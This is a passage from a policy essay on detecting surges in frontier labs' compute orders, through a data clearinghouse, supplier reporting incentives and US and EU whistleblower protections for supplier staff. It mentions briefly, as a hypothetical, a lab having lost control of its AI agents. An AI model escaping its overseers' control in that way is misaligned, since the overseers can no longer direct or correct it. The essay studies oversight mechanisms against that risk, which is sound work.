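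The opioid settlement required the three distributors to pay for an independent clearinghouse that combines their data, so that they and state regulators can see when a pharmacy buys from more than one of them. A similar clearinghouse for computing power could send totals to a regulator without showing Google what Anthropic had ordered from Amazon.

Having several suppliers can also make a report more likely. If four companies know about a surge, the lab will find it harder to identify the one that talked, so reporting carries less risk. Each company may also fear that another will report first and make its own silence look bad. Competition authorities use this fear against price-fixing cartels by offering immunity to the first member that confesses. A supplier that keeps quiet about a lawful order needs no immunity, so the method would work only if suppliers also had a duty to report. TSMC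 warned the Commerce Department when TechInsights was about to publish, which suggests that a company may report once it expects others to talk.

### Employees who speak for themselves

The premise that nobody else would tell officials if suppliers kept quiet is doubtful. If a lab moved a large share of its chips to research agents, many people there would know, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on automated research. But lab employees may have shares and careers to protect, and a supplier's employee who knew about the order could provide independent evidence.

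US law protects whistleblowers through many separate statutes. The table lists five laws and proposals that might apply to an account manager who reported a lab's order.

| Law or proposal | Does it cover a supplier's staff? | Does it cover a lawful surge? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal contractor law (41 U.S.C. 4712) | Yes, if the supplier has federal contracts | Only if she reasonably believes there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety |
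| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Yes, if the supplier is listed on a US stock market | No, it covers suspected fraud and breaches of securities rules |
| California's frontier AI law | Not if the supplier only provides computing power | Only if it poses a serious danger |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, for work-related information | No, it covers breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 |
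| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025 | Probably | Only if someone fails to deal with a substantial and specific danger |

The contractor law is the most promising for staff at the large US clouds, which all have federal contracts. Its wording doesn't require the danger to be related to the contract, though a court might read it more narrowly. A sudden order for chips is not a specific danger, but evidence that the lab had lost control of its agents might be. The law also covers only reports to certain people, including members of Congress, inspectors general, the Justice Department, certain other officials, and managers responsible for investigating misconduct. It doesn't list technical offices such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

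A private banker's case against J.P. Morgan shows how hard it can be to use these protections after reporting a client. Jennifer Sharkey said the bank fired her in 2009 because she urged it to drop a client she suspected of fraud and money laundering. A federal judge accepted that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act could cover a report about a client's conduct. A jury awarded her more than $1 million in 2017, but the court threw out the verdict the following year.

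These laws mainly protect employees from retaliation by their employer. They don't clearly prevent a lab from suing over a broken promise of confidentiality, and the immunity in trade-secret law covers only reports of suspected violations. An employee could try to stay anonymous, but few people at a supplier would know both the size of a lab's order and what the lab had said about it, so her employer might quickly identify her.
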